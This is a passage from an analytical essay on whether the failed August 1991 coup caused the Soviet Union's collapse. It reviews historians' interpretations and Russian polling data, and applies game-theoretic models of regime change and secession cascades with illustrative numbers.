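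The Americans worried most about who would control the nuclear weapons. In November, Ukrainian officials privately told them that Kravchuk would let Moscow keep control of them, and the Belovezha agreement contained a similar public promise. Bush told Yeltsin on 8 December that the participants would have to sort the matter out, "not outside parties like the United States." Privately, Bush worried that the army might intervene. Gorbachev learned of the agreement from Shushkevich, after Bush had already been told.

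### Alma-Ata and Gorbachev's resignation

Nazarbaev, the republican leader who had most consistently supported a new Union, had refused to go to Belovezha and asked for a meeting in his own capital instead. Central Asia's leaders could have challenged the three Slavic republics for dissolving a shared state without asking them, but they had little to gain, since a Union without Russia could have no budget, army or currency.

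On 21 December the leaders of eleven republics met in Alma-Ata and declared that, with the formation of the Commonwealth, the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Georgia sent an observer, and the Baltic states stayed away. The breakup now had a much stronger basis than the 1922 treaty had given it, because every republic still in the Union except Georgia had agreed to it.

Gorbachev resigned because the state he led had broken up; no person, court or parliament removed him. On 25 December he telephoned Bush and asked him to support Yeltsin and to help the republics avoid breaking up any further. Less than two hours later, he announced on television that he was giving up the presidency. According to Miller (2016), in *Looking Back a Quarter Century after the USSR's Collapse*, the Soviet flag over the Kremlin was lowered at 7:32 that evening.

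## 1991 to 2026: the dispute over whether the failed coup caused the collapse

The Soviet flag was lowered four months after the Emergency Committee's defeat, and historians still disagree about how closely the two events were connected. Nearly all agree that the state was already weak before the coup, but they dispute whether the Union, or some smaller version of it, would have lasted if Kryuchkov and his colleagues had not acted in August.

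### Who was left to defend the Union

John Dunlop (2003), in *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics*, makes the most direct causal link between the August coup and the December dissolution, which he calls the direct result of changes that the coup's failure set in motion. He argues that the institutions that would normally have tried to keep the state together were the Party apparatus, the secret police, the arms industry, the Defense Ministry and the administrative organs. Taking part in the coup had compromised all of them, so when events pushed the country toward collapse, there was no way to prevent it.

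The events of autumn 1991 fit this account well, as does the failure of one forecast. In October, the American political scientist Jerry Hough predicted that the Soviet Union would hold together because its army, like most armies, would be willing to shed blood to stop a breakup. Mark Kramer (2004), in *The Reform of the Soviet System*, notes that events undercut this prediction within weeks. Dunlop can explain why the Soviet army did not behave as Hough expected.

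But Dunlop's argument covers only half of the process. It also requires that something else was pushing the country toward collapse, and that the compromised institutions could have stopped it before August. Their record in Tbilisi and Vilnius gives some reason to doubt that they could.

In *The Disintegration of the USSR* (2008), Mary Buckley gives the coup a smaller role. She lists six conditions that made the breakup possible: a reforming leader, the policy of perestroika, the independent groups that Gorbachev encouraged, competitive elections, the national question and the failed coup. She thinks the coup sped up political change to a pace nobody had imagined. But she gives the most weight to the reforming leader, because without him nationalism would have had no legal outlet and the other conditions would not have existed.

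### How much the republics had already decided

In *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?* (2023), a review of Zubok's book, Mark Beissinger argues that the Union was past repair by early 1991. In his account, glasnost let people protest, and protests in one republic encouraged protests in others. By the summer of 1989 there were several revolts at once. The republican elections of 1990 then brought the protesters' demands into parliaments, which were harder to crack down on than crowds. The fall of the communist governments in Eastern Europe had also shown that Moscow would let countries go.

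Beissinger thinks Russia's declaration of sovereignty in June 1990 was probably the most important turning point. It passed by 907 votes to 13, though nobody could have imagined such a declaration three years earlier. In Ukraine, national feeling spread from the west to the center during 1990, and mass protest shifted control of the republic's Communist elite from its pro-Moscow wing to its pro-sovereignty wing. In the south and east, dislike of Moscow moved people more than attraction to Kyiv did. He estimates that at the start of 1991, most of the Soviet elite and a quarter of the population believed nobody could save the system. After that, he writes, "the only remaining questions were when and how far it would fall apart."

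The question of how far the breakup would go includes whether Ukraine, Byelorussia and Kazakhstan would stay in one state with Russia, which is most of what people mean when they ask whether the Soviet Union could have survived. Beissinger could be right about the six republics that were already leaving, and the coup could still have determined what happened to the other nine.

Some of Beissinger's evidence also allows a milder reading. The 907 to 13 vote for sovereignty must have included many deputies who wanted sovereignty inside the Union, since both Communists and their opponents voted in favor. The July treaty provided for federal taxes, a common army and a common currency, and most of the nine leaders had said they would sign it, although Beissinger says that everybody rejected a federal arrangement. His case is stronger if he argues that some of those leaders had little commitment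 to the treaty.

### Leaders and money

Zubok, in *Collapse*, traces the causes of the Soviet collapse to Moscow rather than the republics. As Beissinger summarizes him, Gorbachev unintentionally destroyed the Soviet economic system, dismantled the Party apparatus that held the country together, and then lost a personal struggle with Yeltsin. Zubok thinks better economic plans, adopted in time, could have prevented the breakup.

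The best evidence for Zubok's argument is how quickly Ukraine's voters went from backing a renewed Union in March 1991 to backing independence in December. Worries about food and prices explain so large a swing in nine months better than national feeling that had built up over years. Yeltsin's decision to reform without the other republics was also not inevitable.

Beissinger objects that Zubok offers little evidence for his alternatives. He argues that no economic plan of 1990 could have worked until somebody settled whether Moscow or the republics had the right to carry it out, and that economic crises rarely break up countries. He cites the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who studied 69 countries from 1900 to 2011. At least one sovereign debt crisis occurred in 46 percent of these countries, a domestic debt crisis in 72 percent and a period of runaway inflation in 94 percent.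 Such troubles led to a coup attempt or mass revolt in less than 7 percent of cases, and even more rarely to a breakup along national lines.

These figures make it very unlikely that bad economic policy alone was enough to cause the collapse. They are weaker evidence about such policy in a federation whose members could withhold their taxes, which is closer to what happened, because probably few of the crises in the sample were of that kind.

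Historians who stress personalities also disagree about what Yeltsin wanted. According to Times Higher Education, Plokhy thinks Yeltsin and Gorbachev were both determined to preserve some sort of union, and that it ended more by chance than by design. Robert Service seems to disagree. According to *Fireworks in Daylight*, The Lamp's review of his book *The August Coup* (June 2026), Service portrays Yeltsin as certain that the Soviet empire had to end, leaving him in charge of a new Russia.

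### Could the system have changed and survived?

Many explanations of the collapse assume that the Soviet system could not be reformed without falling apart. Stephen Cohen disputes this in *Was the Soviet System Reformable?* (2004). He argues that the official ideology, the Party's dictatorship, the network of soviets (elected councils), the state economy and the union of republics all changed a great deal between 1985 and 1991. He concludes that the system was reformable and that its end needs another explanation. In his view, a new Union did not have to include all fifteen republics, so Lithuania's departure is not evidence against his argument.

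Kramer was one of five scholars who replied to Cohen. He welcomed Cohen's attack on the habit of treating past events as inevitable, but thought Cohen had confused the Soviet system with the Soviet state, since Communist rule could have ended without the country ending too. Kramer also worried that Cohen made drastic reform sound necessary for the system's survival, when nobody in the 1985 leadership had expected changes as radical as those that followed.

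Kramer finds Cohen least convincing on the economy. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, begun in May 1985, reduced government revenue so much that it fed inflation. A year later the Politburo banned private dealing so broadly that people could not sell flowers they had grown. Kramer rejects Cohen's view that a market economy was taking shape by 1990 and 1991, and sees instead well-placed people seizing what they could while they had the chance.

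Barnes instead criticizes Cohen for listing the parts of the system without examining how each one broke down. This matters because a successful reform of one part could damage another. Competitive elections revived the soviets, much as Cohen says, but they also led to the war of laws.

Service is more pessimistic than Cohen. In *End of the Party*, Thomson reports Service's view that the Soviet Union was too corrupt and politically cynical to absorb much of what Gorbachev was trying to do. In a passage quoted in The Lamp, Service writes that the plotters foresaw disaster if nobody repaired the damage from Gorbachev's policies, "and they were right." Yet Sebestyen says that Service treats the coup as the key moment, and that the plotters hastened everything they most feared. The two views are compatible if the coup determined when and how the Union ended, but not whether it did.

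Barnes would still not call the collapse inevitable. In the mid-1980s the economy was generally providing for Soviet citizens, and a different general secretary could have got by with temporary fixes. He names several men of about Gorbachev's age who might well have governed differently, including Yeltsin, Kravchuk and Pugo.

### No coup and a signed treaty

A small change would have been enough to prevent the coup. Kryuchkov could have believed the KGB analysts who warned him how the public would react. The first three republics would then have signed the New Union Treaty on schedule, and Gorbachev would have dismissed Kryuchkov and the other hardliners soon afterwards.

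The main difficulty is Ukraine, whose parliament had put off debating the treaty until the autumn. Beissinger points out that since November 1990 the republic had increasingly claimed the attributes of an independent state, including its own currency and army, both of which the treaty reserved to the Union. Ukraine would therefore have asked for much looser terms or stayed out. It did stay out in November, and Yeltsin gave this as his reason for not having a Union at all.

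However, Ukraine's Communist deputies voted for independence largely because Yeltsin's behavior in the week after the coup frightened them. Without that fear, there would probably have been no referendum in December. The deputies had benefited from bargaining with Moscow and could have continued to do so.

The treaty would most likely have taken effect in some of the nine republics, with Ukraine still negotiating in 1992 and the other six republics leaving as before. Nobody can say how long it would have lasted. Beissinger thinks a confederation, in which the member states have the final say, would have been unstable, and says no stable one exists. The August treaty gave the Union more power than a confederation would have, but Yeltsin and Nazarbaev were already planning to reduce it.

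This alternative also assumes that the hardliners would not have attempted a coup. They acted because of the treaty and the coming dismissals, so a coup in September, against a treaty already signed, is almost as plausible as no coup at all.

### A coup that succeeded

If Alpha Group had arrested Yeltsin at his country house and the Committee had won, it would have had to govern republics that no longer obeyed Moscow. The first effect of the Committee's apparent success was to speed up Estonia's secession. Estonia declared independence on 20 August, while the Committee still appeared to be in charge.

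Beissinger doubts that the Soviet elite would have killed enough people to reverse this. He says most of its members were bureaucrats formed under Leonid Brezhnev, the cautious leader of the 1960s and 1970s, not Stalinists. The army was angry at having to act as a police force. The plotters also had no way out of the economic crisis. The reviewer in The Lamp, a newspaper reporter in Moscow at the time, compares them to children who burst into the cockpit of a falling aircraft and pull at the levers. The republics would have kept withholding revenue unless soldiers went to collect it.

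Azerbaijan is one good piece of evidence for the other side. In January 1990 Soviet troops put down protests there with great bloodshed and occupied the republic. Beissinger himself thinks Azerbaijan would otherwise have joined the republics trying to leave the Soviet Union. Eighteen months later its leaders were ready to sign the treaty, so force worked there, at least for a time. Thomson suggests that a more autocratic ruler might have kept a weakened Soviet Union going in the same way.

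Predictions about whether a government will shoot have often been wrong in both directions. Hough expected the Soviet army to fight for the Union, and it did not. Kramer recalls that many demonstrators in Beijing in 1989 expected only tear gas and rubber bullets, even as the army moved in. The Committee's hesitation in August is weak evidence about what it would have done after winning, because success might have made its members bolder and its officers more obedient. A victorious Committee might have held most of the Soviet Union's territory for some years. The evidence cannot show how many deaths the generals would have accepted, or what their soldiers would have done the second or third time they had to fire.

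### A failed coup with no elected Russian president

In the last alternative, the coup still fails, but Yeltsin is not president of Russia, an office he had won only ten weeks earlier. This changes less than it seems to, because he had led Russia's parliament since 1990 and had already fought the Union over its budget from that post. Russia would still have been a rival authority to the Union, but its leader would have been chosen by deputies who could also remove him.

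Bond, of the Centre for European Reform, thinks the popular vote was decisive. He believes Gorbachev proved weaker because Yeltsin had a democratic mandate and the support of people on Moscow's streets. The Irish Times' *The August Coup by Robert Service* (2026) reports Service's view that Yeltsin deserves more credit "as an astute handler of a volatile political situation," which emphasizes his political skill more than his office.

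On his first day back in Moscow, Gorbachev defended the Party and chose caretakers whom he dropped a day later. This gives some idea of what he would have done without a strong Russian president. He would probably have punished individuals and kept the institutions. The Union's ministries would have stayed under Union control, and Ukraine's Communists would have had less reason to break with Moscow. If this is right, the transfer of authority to Russia did more damage to the Union than the failure of the coup itself.

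Yeltsin was a large part of why the coup failed. Without him, the crowd would have had no building to defend, the officers would have had nobody else to obey, and the Committee might well have won. The generals could conceivably have ended the coup by themselves, since several of them doubted it. But the army would then have gotten the credit for saving Gorbachev, and nobody knows what the generals would have asked for in return.

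### Caused, hastened or decided the form of

Historians often use "caused" for three different claims. The strictest is that an outcome would not have happened in the next decade or so without the coup. The second is that the coup hastened an outcome that was coming anyway. The third is that the coup decided the form of an outcome that was coming but could have had different borders, different successors or more deaths. Barnes divides the collapse into regime type, state capacity and territory, which helps here because the coup affected each differently.

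The coup hastened the end of the Party's rule. The Party had already lost its monopoly by 1990, and its membership was falling. Buckley notes that in July 1991 Yeltsin ordered its workplace cells in Russia to close, which cut it off from the places where it had always recruited. How the Party would end was less settled. Gorbachev's aides were still liberalizing the draft of a new Party program that August, according to Cohen, and the Party might have split or shrunk into an ordinary one. Because of the coup, it lost its offices, money and newspapers within days.

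Dunlop is most persuasive about state capacity. In mid-August the Union still had a Cabinet, a KGB that answered to Moscow and ministries that no republic had taken over, and by the end of October it had lost all three. It was already losing control of taxes and factories before the coup, which at most hastened that process. But nothing in the preceding months pointed to so sudden a loss of its institutions, and the treaty would have left the Union a working government. The coup therefore caused this loss, although Yeltsin and the republics' leaders did the dismantling.

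Whether the coup caused the Union's territorial breakup depends on the republic. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were already leaving, and the coup brought forward their recognition, perhaps by years. Georgia and Moldova had also refused the new union treaty. Ukraine probably would not have left in 1991 without the coup, although it might have left later. The Central Asian republics had hardly asked to leave, and lost the Union because Russia and Ukraine no longer wanted it.

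The coup did not decide where the new borders ran. Barnes observes that neither economic failure nor loss of faith in communism explains why the country split along every border between republics and no others. The republics already had their own parliaments and governments before August. But the coup did make Russia the main heir to the Union's property, and it probably saved lives by discrediting the people most willing to use troops.

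On this reading, Beissinger is right that a Union of all fifteen republics was finished by early 1991, and Dunlop is right about why no Union remained by the end of the year. Neither can say how a Union of seven or eight republics would have fared.

*Переломный 1991-й*, a collection published by the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti for the thirty-fifth anniversary, is more critical of the treaty. It describes the security chiefs as right to expect the treaty to break up the state, and their coup as the point of no return for communist rule. The second claim is much easier to support than the first, because the treaty never took effect and the chiefs' prediction was never tested.

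### What Russians think of the coup

Most Russians do not take either side. In the latest survey by the Levada Center, an independent pollster that the Russian government has labeled a foreign agent, 53 percent of respondents thought neither side had been right, 15 percent sided with the Emergency Committee and 7 percent with Yeltsin and the democrats (*События августа 1991 года в общественном мнении 35 лет спустя*, September 2026). In 2008, Yeltsin still had more supporters than the plotters, with 17 percent.

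By 2018, the Committee had overtaken Yeltsin. Meduza's *New poll shows narrow majority of Russians think nobody was right* (2018) reports that 13 percent of respondents sided with the Committee and 10 percent with Yeltsin, while 53 percent thought neither side was right and a quarter could not answer. The share who thought neither was right rose to 66 percent in 2021, according to The Moscow Times, and has since fallen. The plotters have gained very little support, and most of the change comes from Yeltsin losing it.

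Levada also asks what kind of event the coup was. The proportion calling it a tragedy with harmful consequences for the country rose from 27 percent in 1994 to 41 percent in 2014, as Interfax's *Poll* (2014) reported. It then fell from 41 to 30 percent in the year before the 2016 survey, according to Kyiv Post's *Poll show​s Russians start to forget about 1991 putsch*, and was back at about four in ten in 2026. Almost as many people now call the coup an episode in a power struggle among the leadership, and only 6 percent call it a victory for democracy. The coup was long over when these shifts occurred, so many people probably hold their opinions of it loosely. In 2016 only half of respondents could correctly describe the events.

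People can call the coup a tragedy without wishing it had succeeded. TASS (2026), the state news agency, reported on a February poll in which two-thirds of respondents said they would vote to preserve the Soviet Union if a referendum were held today. Far fewer Russians side with the coup's leaders, who said they were saving it.

One reason may be that many of them doubt that this was the plotters' purpose. In Levada's 2026 survey, 23 percent thought the plotters mainly wanted to strengthen their own positions, and 17 percent thought they had no clear program. The share who accepted the plotters' own explanation, that they wanted to prevent the breakup, rose from 16 percent in 2001 to 22 percent in 2026, while the share who thought they were trying to keep the Communist Party in power fell from 16 to 9 percent.

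Older surveys suggest that people felt more strongly closer to the time. In *Сегодня 41% россиян расценивают август 1991 г. как историческую развилку* (2006), by FOM, another Russian pollster, 49 percent remembered taking the events to heart. Twenty-four percent said they had sympathized with the Committee's opponents and 13 percent with the Committee. People's memories of their opinions are not very reliable after fifteen years, and FOM asked about past sympathies, not about who was right. Forty-one percent believed that Russia would have developed differently if the plotters had won. Ten years later, bne IntelliNews' *Memories of 1991 Moscow coup start to fade* (2016) reported that just 16 percent would take to the streets to defend democracy against a new coup.

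### The KGB's return to power

Bond argues that the plotters' heirs now rule Russia. Vladimir Putin, a KGB officer until about the time of the coup, became president in 2000. He has reunited most of the old KGB in the Federal Security Service, although foreign intelligence remains separate. He gave former KGB officers some of the country's most important posts, including at the Defense Ministry, the Security Council and the state oil company Rosneft. In 2005 he called the Soviet collapse the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century, and in 2018 he said he would reverse it if he could.

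Kryuchkov spent two years in prison, but Sebestyen writes that he was a guest at Putin's first inauguration and regularly had tea with Putin until his own death in 2007.

Putin's view of the coup is less clear. In a book of interviews published in 2000, he said that the ideals and goals he had when he joined the KGB collapsed during the coup. Bond remarks that this could mean he was dismayed by the KGB's attempt to remove Gorbachev or by its incompetence.

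The word "heirs" fits the security services better than the rest of the Committee's program. Putin has not restored the Communist Party's monopoly or the planned economy, which several of the plotters wanted to protect. The retreat from the hopes of August also started before him. Yeltsin left much of the KGB unreformed, and when parliament challenged his authority in 1993, he ordered troops to shell its building, the same White House he had defended two years earlier. The plotters' outlook came back partly because the people who defeated them had kept the institutions it came from.

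Bond thinks Putin learned from Yeltsin's electoral mandate and the crowds that supported him. Putin has since made sure that no dangerous opponent, such as the anti-corruption campaigner Alexei Navalny, could win such a mandate, and he punishes street protest harshly.

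## When a failed attempt makes a government look weaker, and when stronger

On 18 August 1991 a leader in Kyiv or Tashkent could reasonably believe that Moscow would use the army and the KGB to keep his republic in the Union. Four days later this was much harder to believe, although Moscow had as many soldiers as before and the president was back from Crimea. The coup's failure made Gorbachev look weaker, although one might have expected the opposite. What the people watching learned from it helps explain why.

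### Hidden opinions and sudden revolutions

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power from him, was privately telling associates as late as spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, only weeks before the Tsar fell, did not expect his generation to see a revolution in Russia.

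Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which people profess political opinions they don't hold because expressing their real ones is risky. In his model, each person has a private preference x, between 0 (entirely for the government) and 1 (entirely for the opposition), and expects a share S of the public to side with the opposition. Supporting the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) to them, and supporting the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x). The first term in each sum is the reward for joining that side, which grows with its support. The second is the satisfaction of saying what they think. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny.

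As the opposition grows, joining it becomes worthwhile for people who like it less, and each person who joins makes it larger. A minor event can therefore set off an enormous shift. The model also allows for people who hold out. The Shah's most sincere supporters stayed with him longest, some at great risk to themselves, because pretending to oppose him would have been hardest for them.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989. He argues that by hiding their dislike of their governments, people had given those governments an "aura of invincibility" that misled everyone, including themselves.

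The theory fits the Soviet Union in August 1991 less well. After several years of glasnost and two rounds of elections, Lithuanian nationalists and Yeltsin's supporters were hiding very little. Officials who professed loyalty to the Union while waiting to see who would win fit it better. But the blogger Tom Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, points out that before an uprising nobody can tell a nation of people who hide their opinions from a contented one, which makes it easy to read hidden opinions into the past. Ukraine's Communist deputies voted almost unanimously for independence on 24 August, but no evidence shows that they had secretly wanted it in July. They had clearly changed their view of what Moscow might do to them or for them.

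Kuran notes that after the revolutions of 1989, it no longer seemed plausible that Gorbachev would use the army and the KGB to stay in power. It became plausible again late in 1990, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze resigned and accused Gorbachev of plotting with hardliners to create a dictatorship. People's estimate of Moscow's readiness to use force fell again in August 1991, and this time the officials most willing to order it were in jail.

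### A run on the state

Slee also complains that theories like Kuran's pay too little attention to institutions. The political scientist Steven Solnick focuses on them in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (1996). He asks why modest decentralization brought down the Soviet system when China decentralized more and kept its system intact.

Steven Solnick's *Stealing the State* compares the Soviet collapse to a bank run. A depositor who expects others to withdraw their money should withdraw his own first, even from a sound bank, because the last people in line may get nothing. Soviet officials faced a similar choice with the factories, accounts and buildings they managed for the state, over which reform had given them more control. An official who stayed loyal while his colleagues took these assets risked ending up with a post in an empty organization. Each time a colleague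 took something and went unpunished, the officials who were still loyal had a little more reason to doubt that the organization would last.

The Communist Youth League, or Komsomol, went through this early. In April 1987 its leaders announced new financial rules, which they tried out in fifty-six large local organizations and then extended to the rest. By 1989 each level managed its finances almost entirely on its own. In March 1991 its first secretary, Viktor Mironenko, told Solnick that no republic's branch could leave and still claim a share of the central committee's bank investments. By then the Lithuanian and Estonian branches had already shut down or broken away.

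A central authority can prevent a run if people expect it to punish whoever moves first. China's leaders kept that reputation. Local governments tried to pay Beijing less but kept sending it revenue, and the center's share of taxes settled at about 30 percent after 1987. Before a Party meeting in November 1993, Beijing moved or retired a significant number of provincial Party secretaries and governors, including the Party secretary of Jiangsu, the richest province. Soviet officials, by contrast, took the assets they managed with little interference from Moscow.

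The bank run that Solnick describes in *Stealing the State* began years before August 1991, so the coup did not start it. Barnes points out that Russia survived the same plunder after 1991, which is a good objection to the bank run as a complete explanation. It leaves room for the narrower claim that the coup weakened the threat of force behind the Union's orders. While officials were taking assets, the Union still had the army and the KGB in reserve, and nobody could be sure that it would never use them. According to Solnick, the state was lost once its officials stopped obeying orders from above. After 21 August, the men who might have enforced such orders were under arrest or explaining how they had resisted the orders of the coup's leaders.

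### Why surviving an attack usually helps

A bank that pays every depositor who comes to the counter and still has cash at closing time usually looks safer the next morning. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models regimes that benefit from survival in this way, whether they are currency pegs, banks or dictatorships.

In the model, a very large number of people each decide whether to attack the regime. The regime falls if the share who attack is at least θ, which represents its strength. Someone who attacks gains 1 − c if the regime falls and loses c if it survives, and someone who does nothing gets zero. Attacking is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is at least c. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each person has some private information about it and receives more over time.

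In the first round, the people whose information makes the regime look weakest attack it. If the regime is weak enough, it falls. If it survives, everyone learns that its strength, θ, is above a certain level, and knows that everyone else has learned this too.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how strongly this can discourage a second attempt. Suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If an attack by 40 percent of the public fails, θ must be above 0.4. An attack by 50 percent would have had an even chance of succeeding before the first attempt, but its chance is now 0.1/0.6, or about 17 percent. People who need at least a 30 percent chance of success to take part now stay home.

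The larger a failed attack, the more it discourages people, because the regime must be stronger to have survived it. If the largest attack possible at the time fails, nobody can mount another until people have learned enough new information to outweigh the failure. Regimes therefore pass through calm phases, when no attack can happen, and phases of distress, when a large attack is possible but not certain. Angeletos and his co-authors conclude that a regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts. If so, Beissinger could be right that in early 1991 the Union was too weak to last, but nobody could have worked out from that when it would fall.

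A failed attack can also encourage people. In Bueno de Mesquita's (2010) model, the population sees a revolutionary vanguard's public violence before deciding whether to join in. If the violence reveals more hostility to the government than people had suspected, it can bring out a crowd even though the vanguard itself achieved nothing. Angeletos and colleagues allow for a similar effect in an extension of their model, where people see roughly how many took part in earlier attacks. Defeating outsiders therefore helps a government most when the attack also shows that the outsiders had few supporters.

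### When the attackers are the enforcers

In the basic version of this model, a failed attack leaves the regime as strong as it was before, because the attackers were never part of its strength. In August 1991 the attackers provided most of the regime's strength, because the Union's power in any contest with a republic depended largely on whether the plotters' own KGB, army and police would carry out an order to hold the country together. Kotlyarov (2024) argues that the Soviet elite's secure position had always rested on effective control of these bodies, and calls Gorbachev's loss of control over the security services and the army that summer fatal for the country.

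The republics' leaders therefore had two reasons to think the Union was weak. The chiefs of its armed services had turned on the president, and then they had failed to make the army and the KGB carry out the coup. Singh would attribute that failure to what officers expected of one another. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of his book, calls the case a puzzle because top military leaders supported the coup and it still failed. The review overstates the generals' support, but a republic's leader watching on television would have been puzzled for the same reason.

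Gorbachev also could not claim the victory. If regiments acting on his orders had arrested the Emergency Committee, people would have seen that soldiers still obeyed their president. Instead, he spent the coup under guard at Foros, and the Committee failed because Yeltsin and the crowd resisted it and its own members had doubts.

A failed seizure thus makes a government look stronger when its forces defeat outsiders, and weaker when its own enforcers attack and somebody else stops them, even if they are completely defeated. If one part of an army rebels and another part puts the rebellion down on the government's orders, people learn that some units are loyal and others are not, and their confidence in the government may rise or fall.

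An example with invented numbers shows how far beliefs could move. Suppose a republic's leaders think there is a probability of 0.7 that the center, meaning the central government, is able to enforce unity. They then watch its enforcers attempt a coup that collapses within days. If the center is able, its army and police work well, and so quick a collapse has a probability of only 0.1. If the center is not able, the probability is 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the center is able:

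(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

Now suppose that outsiders attack instead, and the enforcers beat them. This has a probability of 0.9 if the center is able and 0.4 if it is not, so the new belief is:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84

If secession is worthwhile whenever the probability is below 0.5, the republic leaves in the first case and stays in the second, even though both attacks failed.

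The same news has different effects on republics that start with different beliefs. The table uses the same chances of each event as above and varies only the starting belief.

| Belief that the center is able, before the attack | After its enforcers' own coup collapses | After its enforcers beat outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

A republic that starts at 0.4 is already leaving, as Lithuania was, and the coup's collapse only makes it more confident. One that starts at 0.9 stays in either case. The coup changes the outcome for republics in between, which wanted to keep their options open but did not yet think they could safely leave.

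The New York Review of Books rejects Yeltsin's later story that the Union had long been doomed, pointing out that before the coup most republics were ready to sign a treaty that preserved the state in some form, however feeble. Writers looking back tend to forget this. In 2011, The Moscow Times' *The US, Not Gaidar, Killed Yeltsin's Reforms* stated flatly that the putsch had shown that the Soviet Union was finished and that Yeltsin was the only institution of real authority. Kuran would expect such certainty, because a revolution exposes so many hidden conflicts that almost any explanation of it seems obvious afterwards.

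The example's weakest assumption is that the coup's collapse was such strong evidence about the center's ability. Soldiers who would not shoot for a committee of usurpers might have been willing to shoot for a lawful president, and the Committee never ordered the army to fire on the crowd. A cautious leader might have put the chance of a quick collapse at 0.2 under an able center and 0.4 under one that was not. His belief that the center was able would then have fallen only from 0.7 to 0.54, and he would have stayed. But he would have had much less reason to be cautious after Shaposhnikov's radio promise a few days later.

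### How one departure can become six

Each republic's leaders were also watching the other republics. *Coordination and Social Learning*, a theoretical study of another game of regime change, finds that players overreact to public information because they want to coordinate with one another. The coup was highly public, so a leader who privately thought the army might still obey Gorbachev had to consider that leaders of neighboring republics had seen the same pictures and might act on them.

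The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model is a simple way to represent this. Each member of a group acts once a certain number of others have acted, and that number is the member's threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six republics will leave once 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others have left. The first leaves regardless. The next two would leave after two departures, but there has been only one, so they and the other three stay.

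Now suppose that news from Moscow makes leaving seem safer and lowers every positive threshold by one. The thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first republic leaves, and the two with thresholds of 1 follow. Three have now left, so the republics with thresholds of 2 and 3 leave too. That makes five departures, and the last republic needed only four. Small changes in the leaders' willingness to leave are enough to make all six republics go.

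If one of the two republics with a threshold of 2 had lowered it to 1, the thresholds would have been 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the republics would have left one after another until none remained. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe the same sensitivity in larger groups. When Granovetter drew groups of a hundred people at random from one population, the cascades stopped at very different points, even in groups whose average threshold was nearly the same. Surveys or referendums that measure average opinion across the republics are therefore a poor guide to how many will leave.

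The first republic to leave matters more than its size suggests. If the center can keep the republic with a threshold of 0 from leaving, no republic leaves under any of these lists. For the same reason, Solnick's central authorities need a reputation for punishing early defectors. This may also be why the republics' leaders apparently kept Baltic independence off the floor of the Congress in September.

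It is less obvious why a republic should care how many others have left. Slee thinks safety in numbers is a weak explanation, although models of protest usually assume it because a government cannot punish everyone. Protesters in Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered, and a government that can ignore a small protest may feel compelled to crush a large one. Moscow could have reacted the same way as more republics left, because it could tolerate losing Estonia far more easily than losing Ukraine.

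But republics had another reason to follow one another, even if leaving in a group was no safer. Each departure gave Russia more weight in the smaller Union that remained. When Batalov complained in the Ukrainian parliament about a union run by Russians, he was objecting to Yeltsin's appointments, but every republic that left would have made his complaint harder to answer.

### Offices, fear and unequal republics

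Yeltsin was reducing the center's ability while the republics watched, whereas both examples treat it as a fixed quantity that the republics gradually discover. As Russia took over the Union's ministries, many of them became half-state organizations under Russian jurisdiction, according to Barnes. Angeletos and his co-authors consider such changes in another extension of their model. In that extension, an attack becomes inevitable if everyone can see the regime's strength fall far enough, whereas in the basic version an attack cannot become inevitable after the first round.

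Solnick, too, mentions a variant of his argument in which competing authorities bid for the same officials. This variant describes Moscow that autumn better than the bank-run analogy does. A Soviet manager could save himself without stealing his ministry's assets, by keeping his job and taking orders from Yeltsin.

The timing helps separate the effects of what people learned from the effects of what Yeltsin took. Beliefs can change in days, and most of the republics that declared independence after the coup did so by the end of August, which fits an explanation based on learning. Yet on 29 August the leaders of nine republics were still willing to sit on a council under Gorbachev, and the State Bank did not stop the Union's payments until late November. By then the news of the coup was about three months old, so the Union's lack of money and offices better explains why the leaders could not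 rebuild it.

The examples also omit the fear of another coup. In the calculation above, a republic leaves because its leaders think the center is too weak to stop it. But some leaders seem to have feared that the center might soon be strong again, under worse people. Estonia declared independence on 20 August, while the Committee still appeared to be winning. Ukraine's parliament claimed control of all the troops on Ukrainian territory on the same day it declared independence, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had thought them harmless. Leaders with this fear might take their republic out at 0.84 as readily as at 0.28. The declarations alone do not show which belief motivated them, and a leader could easily have held both, thinking the Union might be unable to govern his republic but still able to send tanks into its capital for three days.

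Finally, the cascade counts every republic equally. Kuran's model avoids this by giving each person a weight, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. Weights can change the outcome as much as beliefs can. Under the original thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, only one republic left. If that republic is large enough to count as two, the two republics with thresholds of 2 also leave, which raises the count to four. Those with thresholds of 3 and 4 follow, and then the last one leaves, even though no republic has changed its beliefs about the center.

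Ukraine's absence mattered more than a smaller republic's would have. Yeltsin gave it as his reason for refusing a Union, and he would not have said the same of Kirghizia. Russia does not fit a cascade in which each republic leaves once enough others have, whatever threshold it is assigned, because it had little need to leave a Union whose ministries and bank it was taking over.

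## Other failed seizures from 1917 to 2023 compared with August 1991

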